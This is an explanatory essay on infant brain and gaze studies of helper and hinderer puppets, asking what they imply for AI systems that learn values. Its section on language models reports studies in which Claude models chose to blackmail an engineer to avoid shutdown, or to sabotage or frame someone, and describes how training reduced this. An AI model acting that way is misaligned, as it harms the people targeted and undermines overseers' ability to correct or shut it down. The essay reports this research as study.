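In electroencephalography (EEG), the infant wears a net of electrodes that pick up changes in voltage on the scalp. EEG shows very precisely when the brain responds, but not where. The response to a single picture may be only a few microvolts (millionths of a volt), and other brain activity, blinks and wriggling easily hide it.

Researchers therefore show many pictures of the same kind, line up the recordings at the moment each picture appeared, and average them. Activity unrelated to the picture is positive in some recordings and negative in others, so it tends to cancel out. The remaining signal is the event-related potential, the brain's typical response to that kind of picture.

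The noise left after averaging shrinks with the square root of the number of pictures. If a single recording contains 20 microvolts of noise, an average of 20 recordings contains about 4.5 and an average of eight about 7. Infants soon get bored or upset, so they see few pictures and their averages are always somewhat noisy.

| Measure | Where and when | What researchers take it to show |
|---|---|---|
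| Nc | Negative wave over the front and centre of the head, about 300 to 700 milliseconds after a picture appears | Attention |
| P400 | Positive wave towards the back of the head, from about 250 milliseconds | Processing of social information |
| Frontal asymmetry | Difference between the left and right sides of the front of the head during an event | Approach or avoidance |

These interpretations come from earlier experiments. The Nc is larger when a picture is rare or the infant is paying close attention. The P400 is larger when infants see someone point towards an object than away from it, and also varies with the emotion on a face.

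Frontal asymmetry is not an event-related potential. Researchers measure the strength of a slow rhythm called alpha on each side and calculate

asymmetry = ln(right alpha power) − ln(left alpha power).

Alpha weakens where the brain is more active, so a higher score means relatively more activity on the left. Infants tend to show this pattern when they reach for their mothers, and the opposite when a stranger's approach upsets them. But the pattern may reflect an urge to approach without liking, since research on adults has also linked it to anger. An infant who was angry with the hinderer might therefore show it too.

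### Helpers and hinderers in the P400

Gredebäck, Kaduk and colleagues (2015) were the first to look for a P400 difference, in *The neuropsychology of infants' pro-social preferences*. Fourteen six-month-olds watched cartoons of the hill scene at home on two days and again in the laboratory. They then saw still pictures of the helper and the hinderer, one at a time, at least about 20 times each. The P400 was larger for the helper, averaging 2.4 microvolts against −1.0 for the hinderer, and the Nc did not differ reliably.

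The pictures showed no helping, and each shape was the helper for some infants and the hinderer for others, so the brain responses probably reflected what the infants remembered about each character. In a second experiment, another 14 infants saw the same characters push an eyeless ball that never moved by itself. This time the P400 did not differ reliably, but the Nc did.

Based on the published figures, chance alone would produce a gap this large between the two experiments' P400 results in only about one in 100 pairs of experiments. But the climber in the first experiment bounced three times on the hilltop after the helper had pushed it up, and the ball in the second did not. Scarf and colleagues' explanation therefore remains possible, because infants might have remembered the helper as the shape that went with the bounce.

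Tan and Hamlin (2022), in *Infants' neural responses to helping and hindering scenarios*, repeated the test with 42 six-month-olds and 32 twelve-month-olds. They again found a P400 difference and no Nc difference, but this time the P400 was larger for the hinderer (5.4 microvolts) than for the helper (3.3 microvolts).

Both teams could explain their results. Gredebäck and colleagues had predicted a larger response to the helper because the P400 is larger for ordinary, purposeful actions. They suggested that six-month-olds process positive social acts more readily. Tan and Hamlin pointed out that the P400 is also larger for negative expressions and untrustworthy faces, and that infants may see more agency in characters who cause harm. If a larger response to either character can count as social processing, the theory is hard to refute.

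*Examining the Robustness of Neural Correlates of Infants’ Sociomoral Evaluations* (Soleimani, Tan and colleagues, 2025) was a better test because the researchers had predicted the direction of the effect. It used the box scene with 36 six-month-olds and 37 twelve-month-olds. A cow puppet tried five times to open a clear box with a colourful book inside. One cat then helped it lift the lid, and another jumped on the lid to keep it shut. As predicted, the P400 was larger for the hinderer (9.4 microvolts against 7.9), and the Nc did not differ.

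Each of the three P400 differences only just reached statistical significance. Chance alone would produce a difference as large as Gredebäck and colleagues' in about one in 26 experiments, Tan and Hamlin's in one in 32, and Soleimani and colleagues' in one in 24. The two that agree are more convincing together, because chance alone would produce a combined result that strong only about one time in 300.

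Small choices in the analysis can matter when results are this close to the threshold. Soleimani and colleagues followed the 2022 procedure closely but used a stricter rule for discarding extreme values, which removed five infants from the P400 analysis. They found a stronger effect when they moved the time window to fit the wave's actual peak. Both studies come from Hamlin's laboratory, so a replication by another laboratory would be valuable.

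### Attention, approach and avoidance

Results from the remaining measures are less consistent. Licht, Addabbo and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signatures to prosocial and antisocial interactions in young infants*, tested 24 infants aged about five and a half months with another version of the box scene. After watching two helping films and two hindering ones, the infants saw short sequences of four still frames that gave the impression of the action unfolding.

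Hindering produced a larger Nc, which suggests it drew more attention. Helping produced a larger N290, an earlier wave that responds to faces, and a larger LPP, a later wave that researchers link to fuller evaluation. The P400 did not differ between the two.

The N290 and Nc differences arose while the first frame was on screen, when the helper or hinderer was beside the box but had not yet done anything, so the infants cannot have been responding to an act they were watching. They may have remembered what each puppet did. The LPP came later, but its difference may just be the Nc difference continuing. Over the same part of the head, the voltage was about 4.5 microvolts lower for hindering during the Nc and still 3.9 lower during the LPP. Licht and colleagues say that the later difference might reflect lasting attention to hindering.

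Their averages are also noisier than the others because they used about eight sequences of each kind per infant, and as few as five for some, while the other teams required at least ten pictures of each character. PsyPost's *Infants brainwaves reveal they can distinguish helpful and harmful actions* (2023) suggests that infants may "inherently" find helpful actions more engaging, but the experiment doesn't show whether the response was learned.

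Cowell and Decety had found the reverse Nc pattern in children aged 12 to 24 months. The Nc was larger for cartoons of people sharing and helping than for cartoons of people shoving, tripping and hitting. In a separate test with the hill scene, the children's frontal asymmetry suggested more avoidance during hindering than during helping.

| Study | Infants | Scene | Larger P400 | Larger Nc | More approach during |
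|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cowell and Decety | 12 to 24 months | Hill for asymmetry, cartoons for Nc | Not reported | Kind acts | Helping |
| Gredebäck and colleagues | 6 months | Hill | Helper | No difference | Not reported |
| Tan and Hamlin | 6 and 12 months | Hill | Hinderer | No difference | Helping, at 6 months only |
| Licht and colleagues | 5 months | Box | No difference | Hindering | Not reported |
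| Soleimani and colleagues | 6 and 12 months | Box | Hinderer | No difference | No difference |

Tan and Hamlin suggest that the Nc may respond to acts and the P400 to the characters who performed them. This fits the table fairly well, but the two studies that found an Nc difference found it in opposite directions. In Licht and colleagues' study, the Nc difference also appeared when infants could see only which character was present.

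The evidence for frontal asymmetry is weaker. Tan and Hamlin found the expected pattern at six months, especially during the push, but not at 12 months, which is closer to the age of Cowell and Decety's children. Soleimani and colleagues found it at neither age and concluded that it may not be robust or may not extend beyond the hill scenario. Among the 24 twelve-month-olds who made a choice in Tan and Hamlin's study, those with a stronger approach response after helping were less likely to reach for the helper, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

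The infants in these studies did not show a preference for the helper when reaching either. In Tan and Hamlin's study, 26 of 62 infants chose the helper, and in Licht and colleagues' study, 10 of 21 did. This is weak evidence against the preference, because the infants chose after a long EEG session. Many of the infants in Tan and Hamlin's study were fussy by then, and some refused to choose.

### Gaze and pupils

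An eye-tracker shows which parts of a scene an infant looks at, and in what order. An infant who looks from the climber to the hilltop while the climber is still struggling may be anticipating where the climber wants to go. Pupil size is a rough measure of arousal. Pupils widen when people are excited, surprised or making an effort, but they also widen in dim light.

Tan and Hamlin (2021), in *Mechanisms of social evaluation in infancy*, used both measures with 34 five-month-olds. The infants watched six cartoons of the hill scene, saw the helper and hinderer side by side in a 30-second test, and then repeated the sequence. The climber did not bounce at the top. Over the two tests, exactly half of the infants looked longer at the helper. In the second test alone, they looked at the helper for 4.4 seconds and the hinderer for 3.4, but the researchers had not planned to analyse the tests separately.

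Infants who looked back and forth more often between the climber and the hilltop during the failed climbs later spent a larger share of their time looking at the helper (a correlation of 0.46). The researchers had registered this analysis in advance. In an exploratory analysis, the 18 infants who had looked at the hilltop at all spent 56 percent of their looking time on the helper, a small but statistically significant preference.

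We would expect this if infants have to recognise the climber's goal before they can favour the helper. But the infants who looked at the hilltop may simply have been more attentive. Infants who looked longer at the two characters during the tests also favoured the helper more, with a correlation of 0.41. The tracker registered infants' gaze only 47 percent of the time on average, so it may have missed some glances at the hilltop, although the amount of missing data was unrelated to the main results.

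Some infants may instead like things that are high up or moving upwards. Tan and Hamlin reject this because infants who watched the helper longer as it moved up the hill did not reliably favour it more. The correlation between the two was 0.17, but with 34 infants the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.5. Showing a control group an inanimate ball would have been a better test.

Infants also looked longer at the climber than at the hinderer (6.4 seconds versus 3.4), but showed no reliable difference between the climber and the helper. Cowell and Decety's older children looked longer at the helper than at the climber, but equally at the climber and the hinderer. In both studies, attention shifted towards the climber when it was hindered. The infants may have been concerned for the climber or wary of the hinderer, or a shape moving down a hill may simply attract attention.

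Infants' pupils were wider after helping than after hindering. Compared with before the film began, they were 0.23 millimetres wider as the helper left the scene and 0.06 millimetres wider as the hinderer left. A difference this large would arise by chance in fewer than one in 1,000 experiments, making it the study's clearest result.

The result is hard to interpret, though. If hindering upset the infants, their pupils should have widened. Tan and Hamlin tentatively suggest that the infants briefly lost interest as the hinderer left. The screen's brightness stayed constant, but the helper left downhill and the hinderer uphill, and without a control group we can't tell whether the direction of movement affected the infants' pupils. The pupil responses also did not predict which character an infant preferred.

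### Social or merely attentional?

When infants' P400 response differs between helpers and hinderers but their Nc response does not, researchers infer that infants process the two socially and do not just pay more attention to one. The P400 results give this inference some support, but it has two weaknesses.

Failing to find an Nc difference does not show that attention was equal, because a small difference could easily be lost in noisy recordings. The P400 may also respond to things other than social information. To test this, researchers could show infants two lifeless shapes, one paired with a pleasant tune and the other with an unpleasant noise, and then record the P400 to each shape alone. If it differed between the shapes, the P400 results could no longer count against the association account.

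Gredebäck and colleagues also used their result to ask how much infants need to understand. The P400 may come from the superior temporal sulcus, a groove along the side of the brain that responds to gaze, body movements and purposeful actions. They found no sign that the frontal areas people use to think about others' thoughts were involved, so they favour a simpler kind of social perception. That would fit Spelke's view, and also the idea that infants recognise friendly movement as SocialGNN does. But EEG can easily miss activity, and finding where a wave comes from requires further analysis.

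Even a purely social response could be learned. *Neural correlates of action perception at the onset of functional grasping* (Bakker, Daum and colleagues, 2015) reports that the P400 differed between sensible and odd whole-hand grasps in six-month-olds, and in those five-month-olds who could already grasp that way themselves. It did not differ for precise fingertip grasps, which infants of this age cannot make. Practice may produce the P400 difference, or the difference and the grasping skill may both depend on maturation, but the P400 is clearly not a marker of innate knowledge.

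Every infant in the hill studies had just learned which shape was the helper, but the dispute is about whether their way of evaluating that shape is innate or learned. A brain wave recorded at a single age cannot show this. Researchers would need to relate the brain wave to differences in what infants have experienced.

### Parents who care about injustice

According to Tan and Hamlin's summary, Cowell and Decety found that children's Nc responses to kind and harmful acts were linked both to whether they reached for the helper and to how sensitive their parents were to injustice. Neuroscience News' *Infants’ Moral Development Affected by Parents’ Views on Justice* adds that the children who reached for the helper were those whose brain responses differed most between kind and harmful behaviour.

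The link with parents is the only brain finding that bears directly on whether social evaluation is learned. It fits Heyes's suggestion that parents pass on norms through their emotional reactions. But the word "affected" in the headline overstates the result, because the study found only a correlation, and genes shared by parents and children could also explain it.

Another problem is the small sample, which Tan and Hamlin give as 25 children. With that many, a correlation has to reach about 0.4 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation were 0.2, about the size of the link between mothers' sensitivity and infants' attachment, the study would have had about a one-in-six chance of detecting it, and any significant correlation it found would have been at least twice the true size. Detecting a correlation of 0.2 reliably would take about 190 children.

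Running many analyses also raises the chance of a false positive. Cowell and Decety measured frontal asymmetry, the Nc and a later slow wave, as well as eye movements. Relating just the three brain measures to both reaching and parents' views would take six tests. If there were no real relationships and the tests were independent, at least one would still be significant about a quarter of the time.

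The Nc mainly reflects attention, so even if the link is real and parents cause it, they might be teaching children to notice mistreatment without teaching them to dislike it. The children were also between one and two years old, so their parents may have adjusted an existing response rather than created it.

None of the three later brain studies described here reported trying to replicate the finding about parents, although the mothers in Licht and colleagues' study were already filling in a questionnaire about their infants' temperament.

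## Do AI systems that learn values need built-in priors?

Nobody can write out everything people care about as a list of rules, so some researchers want AI systems to learn values from people, as children seem to. This suggests an argument from infants to machines:

1. Infants start with priors about other people.
2. They need those priors to learn what people value.
3. An AI system that learns values therefore needs such priors too.

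Nearly everyone accepts some version of the first step, since every learning account gives the infant something to start with. But the second step doesn't follow. An infant has only a few months of experience, while a large language model trains on more text than anyone could read in a thousand lifetimes. A prior that makes up for scarce data may be unnecessary when data are plentiful. The third step also has a gap, because a machine's designers could program in the same prior, or the machine could learn it from other data first.

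The argument also blurs the difference between working out what others want and caring whether they get it. A hinderer needs to know the climber's goal as much as a helper does. In the Bayesian model of helping, ρ represents how much one agent cares about another's success. It doesn't depend on how well the agent infers goals, so an assistant that understood its user perfectly would still hinder them if its ρ were −1.

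Liking helpers is different from being helpful, since even a selfish infant may like them. Developers mostly want an AI system to be helpful, so even conclusive evidence that infants innately like helpers would be only indirectly relevant to their work.

### Why behaviour alone cannot reveal values

A better argument for priors comes from inverse reinforcement learning and doesn't depend on infants. In this method, a program infers a person's reward function from their behavior. The reward function describes how much the person values each possible action or outcome. Most such programs assume that people choose what is best for them, apart from random mistakes. But people also make systematic mistakes, so the program has to infer two unknowns at once, the person's rewards and the "planner" that turns them into actions.

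*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that an agent's behaviour alone cannot determine both what it wants and how rationally it pursues it. Suppose Ben is reaching for a cup, and Anna can either pass it to him or move it further away. She always passes it. She may want to help Ben and be choosing the right action, or she may want to hinder him and be consistently choosing the wrong one.

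| Explanation | Reward for passing | Reward for moving it away | How Anna chooses | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 1 | −1 | Takes the action with the higher reward | Passes the cup |
| Perverse | −1 | 1 | Takes the action with the lower reward | Passes the cup |
| Reflex | 0 | 0 | Passes cups whatever the reward | Passes the cup |

All three explanations fit Anna's behavior perfectly. Under Bayes' rule, evidence that is equally probable under every explanation leaves their probabilities unchanged. If an observer starts 90 percent confident that Anna is helpful and gives the other two explanations 5 percent each, those probabilities will be the same after she has passed the cup a thousand times.

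Watching Anna in other situations wouldn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann show that even if an observer knew what she would do in every possible situation, any reward function would fit her behaviour when paired with a suitable planner. Random mistakes don't help either. In the softmax rule, the probability of an action depends on β multiplied by its utility. If we reverse the sign of both, their product stays the same, and so does every prediction.

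The choice between explanations matters once a machine acts on it. An assistant that accepted the perverse explanation would take cups away from Ben because it had inferred that Anna really wanted this.

When theories fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. The perverse explanation is the helpful one with two minus signs added, so the two are about equally simple. The reflex explanation may even be simpler than a realistic account of what a person wants, which would have to include all the quirks of human error. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for things, and the effect is apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic account must be more complicated, but they don't prove it.

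Another simple explanation is that people want whatever they happen to do. An observer who believed this would conclude that the climber slid back down the hill because it wanted to. An infant has to assume that agents can fail in order to see the climber as trying to reach the top.

### What kind of prior this requires

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people judge what others want and when they are mistaken, and that these judgments often agree. They conclude that people must share priors "that are not learned from observations". This conclusion is much weaker than the claim that humans have an innate moral core, though it sounds like nativism.

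These observations are of behaviour, but an infant can also draw on its own feelings. It knows that it wanted the toy it failed to reach. To apply this to the climber, it has to assume that others are like itself. It can't derive that assumption from watching them, but the assumption might come from a general, non-moral tendency to treat similar things alike.

The paper calls such priors "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about which aims are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They aren't moral assumptions, and an observer needs them to understand a torturer as much as a nurse. Some can be very weak. Assuming that people get what they want more often than they would by chance is enough to rule out the perverse explanation, though not the others.

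The prior does not have to be innate in a machine either, and "innate" has no very clear meaning there. Programmers can write the prior into the code or let the machine learn it from people's descriptions of one another. Someone who says about Anna, "She was trying to help him, but she misread the label," is judging both her rewards and her planner. Strictly speaking, the theorem applies to these descriptions too, because writing is also behaviour. A machine that learns from them can predict what people would say about Anna, but treating what they say as true requires a further assumption. Its designers make that assumption when they decide to use such descriptions as a guide.

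People's judgments are an imperfect guide. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people in different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and that the order of questions can change what people say about their own values. A machine that learns its prior from people will also learn these inconsistencies.

### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

The theorem shows that a value learner needs some prior, but not how much. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) introduces a test for comparing infants with machines on part of this question. The test adapts violation-of-expectation experiments into animations of simple shapes moving around a grid, seen from above. Each episode has eight short trials that show how an agent behaves, followed by a final trial that is either expected or unexpected. A program should rate the unexpected ending as less plausible.

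The benchmark has five tasks, which ask whether the viewer expects that:

- an agent will go for the same *object* as before, even if it has moved;
- a different agent may have different preferences;
- an agent may settle for another object when it can't reach its favourite;
- an agent will fetch a key only when it needs one to get to its goal;
- an agent will take an efficient path, unless it has behaved inefficiently before.

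Gandhi and colleagues tested neural networks on episodes that required them to combine what they had learned from simpler ones. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Tan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) then compared three of those networks with an inverse-planning model. The scores are the percentage of pairs in which the program rated the expected ending as more plausible, so guessing would give 50.

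| Task | Bayesian model | Three neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Same object, new place | 99.7 | 26.3 to 48.3 |
| Different agents | 99.2 | 48.2 to 50.3 |
| Unreachable favourite | 99.7 | 74.0 to 81.6 |
| Fetching a key | 98.5 | 67.0 to 79.9 |
| Efficient paths | 96.0 | 82.5 to 88.8 |

The score of 26.3 is the most informative, because a network that is wrong about three times in four has probably learned where the agent usually went rather than what the agent was after. The scores for keys make the networks look more capable than they were. All three were right about 99 percent of the time when there was no barrier, but they scored between 47 and 63 percent when they had to recognise that a key was useful only if a barrier blocked the way.

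In 2023, Gala Stojnić and colleagues reported testing eleven-month-olds on the benchmark. The infants expected agents to seek objects rather than places, and to take efficient paths. The neural networks in the study did not capture what the infants knew.

Tan and colleagues attribute their model's success to its structured prior knowledge. The model assumes from the start that agents have goals, that each agent's preferences persist from one trial to the next, and that agents move more or less efficiently. Its efficiency parameter can take only positive values, so it gives zero prior probability to an agent that works against its own goals. Tan and colleagues thus solved this part of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem by assumption, which is the only way to solve it.

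But the comparison doesn't show that machines need this knowledge built in. The Bayesian model also received the exact position of everything on the grid, the effort each step takes and the rule that keys open locks. One of the networks had to start from video, so it is hard to say how much of the gap came from the assumptions about agents and how much from this extra information.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest because they come from small networks trained on little besides shapes on a grid, whereas today's models are trained on an enormous range of text and images. Nobody seems to have published BIB scores for the leading models of 2026, so there is still no direct comparison between them and infants. Newer benchmarks test related abilities. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) compares children with models that handle both images and text on cognitive tasks. *BabyReasoningBench*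 (2026) adapts classic infant experiments for language models trained on the kind of language young children encounter.

The second approach is especially useful here because researchers can control everything such a model learns from. For example, they could leave out all talk of helping and see whether the model still predicts that helpers will keep helping.

A perfect score on BIB would still be evidence only about understanding, because none of the benchmark's tasks includes a helper or a hinderer, or measures which agent the viewer prefers.

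### Where caring might come from

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), by Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman and colleagues, makes the best-known case for giving machines an infant's understanding of people. Lake and colleagues argue that children learn so much from so little because they begin with "start-up software", including an intuitive psychology of agents and goals, and that machines need something equivalent. They allow that a machine might learn this knowledge, though readers often take the paper as a call to build it in. Their argument is about helping machines learn quickly and flexibly, and it gives no reason to think a machine with this knowledge would be kind.

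The philosopher Peter Railton is more optimistic about learning. He thinks people and other animals build models of their surroundings that include where things are and what is good or bad about each option. In his view, infants also learn who is likely to be helpful or harmful, and can do so from a standpoint other than their own. He thinks general abilities such as causal reasoning and empathic simulation are enough for this, without an innate moral faculty. If he is right, an artificial system with similar abilities might also learn to respond to what matters ethically.

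The difficulty with empathic simulation is that a child who imagines someone else's pain usually feels a little bad, whereas a machine might simulate the same pain accurately and have no reason to prevent it. A machine can use general learning to work out what is good or bad *for someone*, but something else has to make that matter to the machine.

For people, that something might be innate, but evolution would have had trouble building it. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, describes the problem in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). Suppose we want an AI system to value trees. Before training, we can't write code that finds the system's concept of a tree and rewards the system for thinking about it, because we don't know where in the network the concept will form. Turner argues that genes likewise can't contain instructions to feel good whenever you think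 about helping a friend, because nothing in them indicates where a particular brain will store that thought.

Genes can more easily use signals that arrive at a predictable place, such as those from the eyes. Turner accepts that genes could build a detector for cute faces and connect it to a reward. He concludes that our values develop from fairly simple rewards through learning. He put the chance that genes have direct access to several interesting kinds of thought at under 4 percent, raised it to 8 percent after a conversation with another researcher, and later lowered it to 3 percent.

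Five-day-olds might prefer to watch helping because of a simple visual detector for coordinated movement, which Turner's argument allows. A general liking for helpers would be much harder to hardwire, because help takes so many forms. But the argument is most convincing if infants have to learn the relevant concepts from scratch. If Spelke is right that infants have a working system for agents and goals from birth, genes might well be able to connect that system to feelings.

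Readers of Turner's essay raised other objections. One pointed out that animals regulated hunger and avoided danger long before they had complex brains, so evolution could attach new goals to existing bodily signals without locating a concept. Another suggested that a crude innate detector could train a more sophisticated learned one, as in imprinting. Chicks are a good example because their genes don't have to encode what their own mother looks like.

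*The heritability of human values* criticises Turner's view using behaviour genetics, which studies how genes contribute to differences between people. But genes could make people's values differ without access to their thoughts. A gene that makes a baby slightly more distressed by crying might make the child more sympathetic, and Turner accepts indirect effects of this kind.

Steven Byrnes, whose work influenced Turner's, gives innate drives a larger role. In his account, much of the brain learns from scratch, but older parts such as the hypothalamus and brainstem contain inborn drives, including social ones. He too has to explain how an inborn drive could recognise a learned thought about another person. He suggests that when we imagine someone else's feelings, this briefly sets off some of the same signals as having those feelings ourselves, and that the older parts of the brain detect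 and respond to these signals.

If Byrnes is right, a machine that learned from the same experiences as a child but had different drives could end up with quite different values. A designer would then need to know what the child's drives are, and being able to predict what people want would not be enough. But Byrnes's account is still largely a hypothesis about the brain, and infants' choices between puppets can't easily confirm it.

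### What language models start with

Language models allow a more direct test of how far learned values can go. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. Its developers then train it further to behave as they want. The pretraining text includes many descriptions of what people want, regret, praise and resent, so the model begins this second stage with a rich prior about people that it learned from the text.

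Knowing about values has not been enough to make models act on them. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which Anthropic's Claude models faced fictional dilemmas, such as whether to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Models that chose blackmail often acknowledged in their reasoning that it might be blackmail, or at least ethically doubtful, but went ahead to protect their assigned goal.

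Kutasov and colleagues attribute this behaviour largely to the prior. Most of Claude's safety training at the time consisted of ordinary conversations, which didn't prepare it for acting on its own with access to email. They think the model therefore fell back on what it had learned about how AI systems behave, much of it probably from science fiction. Models misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

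The researchers then tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples that also discuss the ethical reasons | 30 million tokens | About 3% |
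| Advice to *people* facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The training on advice is the most striking case because it looked least like the tests. The model had learned something from advising people that carried over to its own decisions. Another experiment reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent by training on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave.

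The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, misbehaviour rose to 19 percent. The developers had already decided what good behaviour was and written much of it down, so this process is very different from learning values by watching what people do.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show even more clearly that a learned prior can serve the same purpose as a built-in one. They trained models on documents discussing a set of values before the usual training in how to behave. Two models given identical training in behaviour could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on first. The examples of behaviour alone didn't determine what the models learned, much as Anna's behaviour alone isn't enough to establish what she wants.

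It is less clear how far these learned values extend. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to develop training methods against ten specific faults, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

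These findings are compatible, because it is probably easier to remove a fault that researchers can define and measure than to give a model a character that stays consistent in every situation. Kutasov and colleagues found that training directly on dilemmas like those in the tests improved the test results without reducing misbehaviour in separate, broader audits. They also found that models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe. A model can apparently learn what its character is supposed to value without fully adopting those values.

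Patchy generalisation in these models doesn't show that learned values need an innate foundation, because there is no AI system with innate values to compare them with. Human values are patchy too, as with the 14-month-olds who preferred a thief when the victim didn't share their taste in food. Some of the language models' failures also came from a bad prior rather than the lack of one. If models misbehave partly because they have read too many stories about treacherous machines, training them on better stories is a reasonable remedy, and it seems to have helped.

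Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most language models of the time were "pretty well aligned", though he remained very worried about future ones. If he was right about those models, a system can behave acceptably in most situations without anything like an innate moral core. Evidence about infants can't show whether it would still do so with far greater abilities, or when no one could check its work.

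### What the infant dispute could tell designers

If researchers established that infants have an innate moral core, it would be strong evidence against Turner's conclusion, because it would show that evolution had given a learner a concern with how individuals treat one another. It would also make ordinary human upbringing a less reassuring model for AI. Most children turn out reasonably decent, but if they start with a moral core, a machine without one might not turn out decent after the same upbringing. The machine still might not need an innate core, since training might produce the same result another way. Engineers also couldn't learn how to build such a core from experiments with puppets.

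If Spelke is right that infants understand people before they know that helping is good, designers would have a reason to treat understanding people and caring about them as separate problems. Language models have made much more progress on understanding than on caring, and they made it by training on text. This shows that a machine can discuss people's goals intelligently without starting with Spelke's core systems. It doesn't refute her account of infants, because infants learn without text.

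If infants learn to like helpers from the way their caregivers treat them, then a learner can acquire social evaluation without a built-in preference for helpers. That would encourage anyone who hopes to teach values to machines. But infants also get hungry, enjoy comfort and depend completely on other people. A language model does not, so receiving good care might teach an infant something that a model would not learn from reading about it. Before applying the finding to machines, researchers would have to find out which features of care and which of the infant's needs were responsible.

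Infants may also have no general preference for helpers in their first year, as the 37-laboratory study suggests. The argument from infants to machines would then be much less interesting, because there would be no early moral achievement to explain. Designers would have more to learn from older children, who acquire many of their values while talking with other people about what they did and why. The experiments with Claude are closer to that situation than to the hill task, and they suggest that a machine can learn things from reasons that it does not learn from examples alone.
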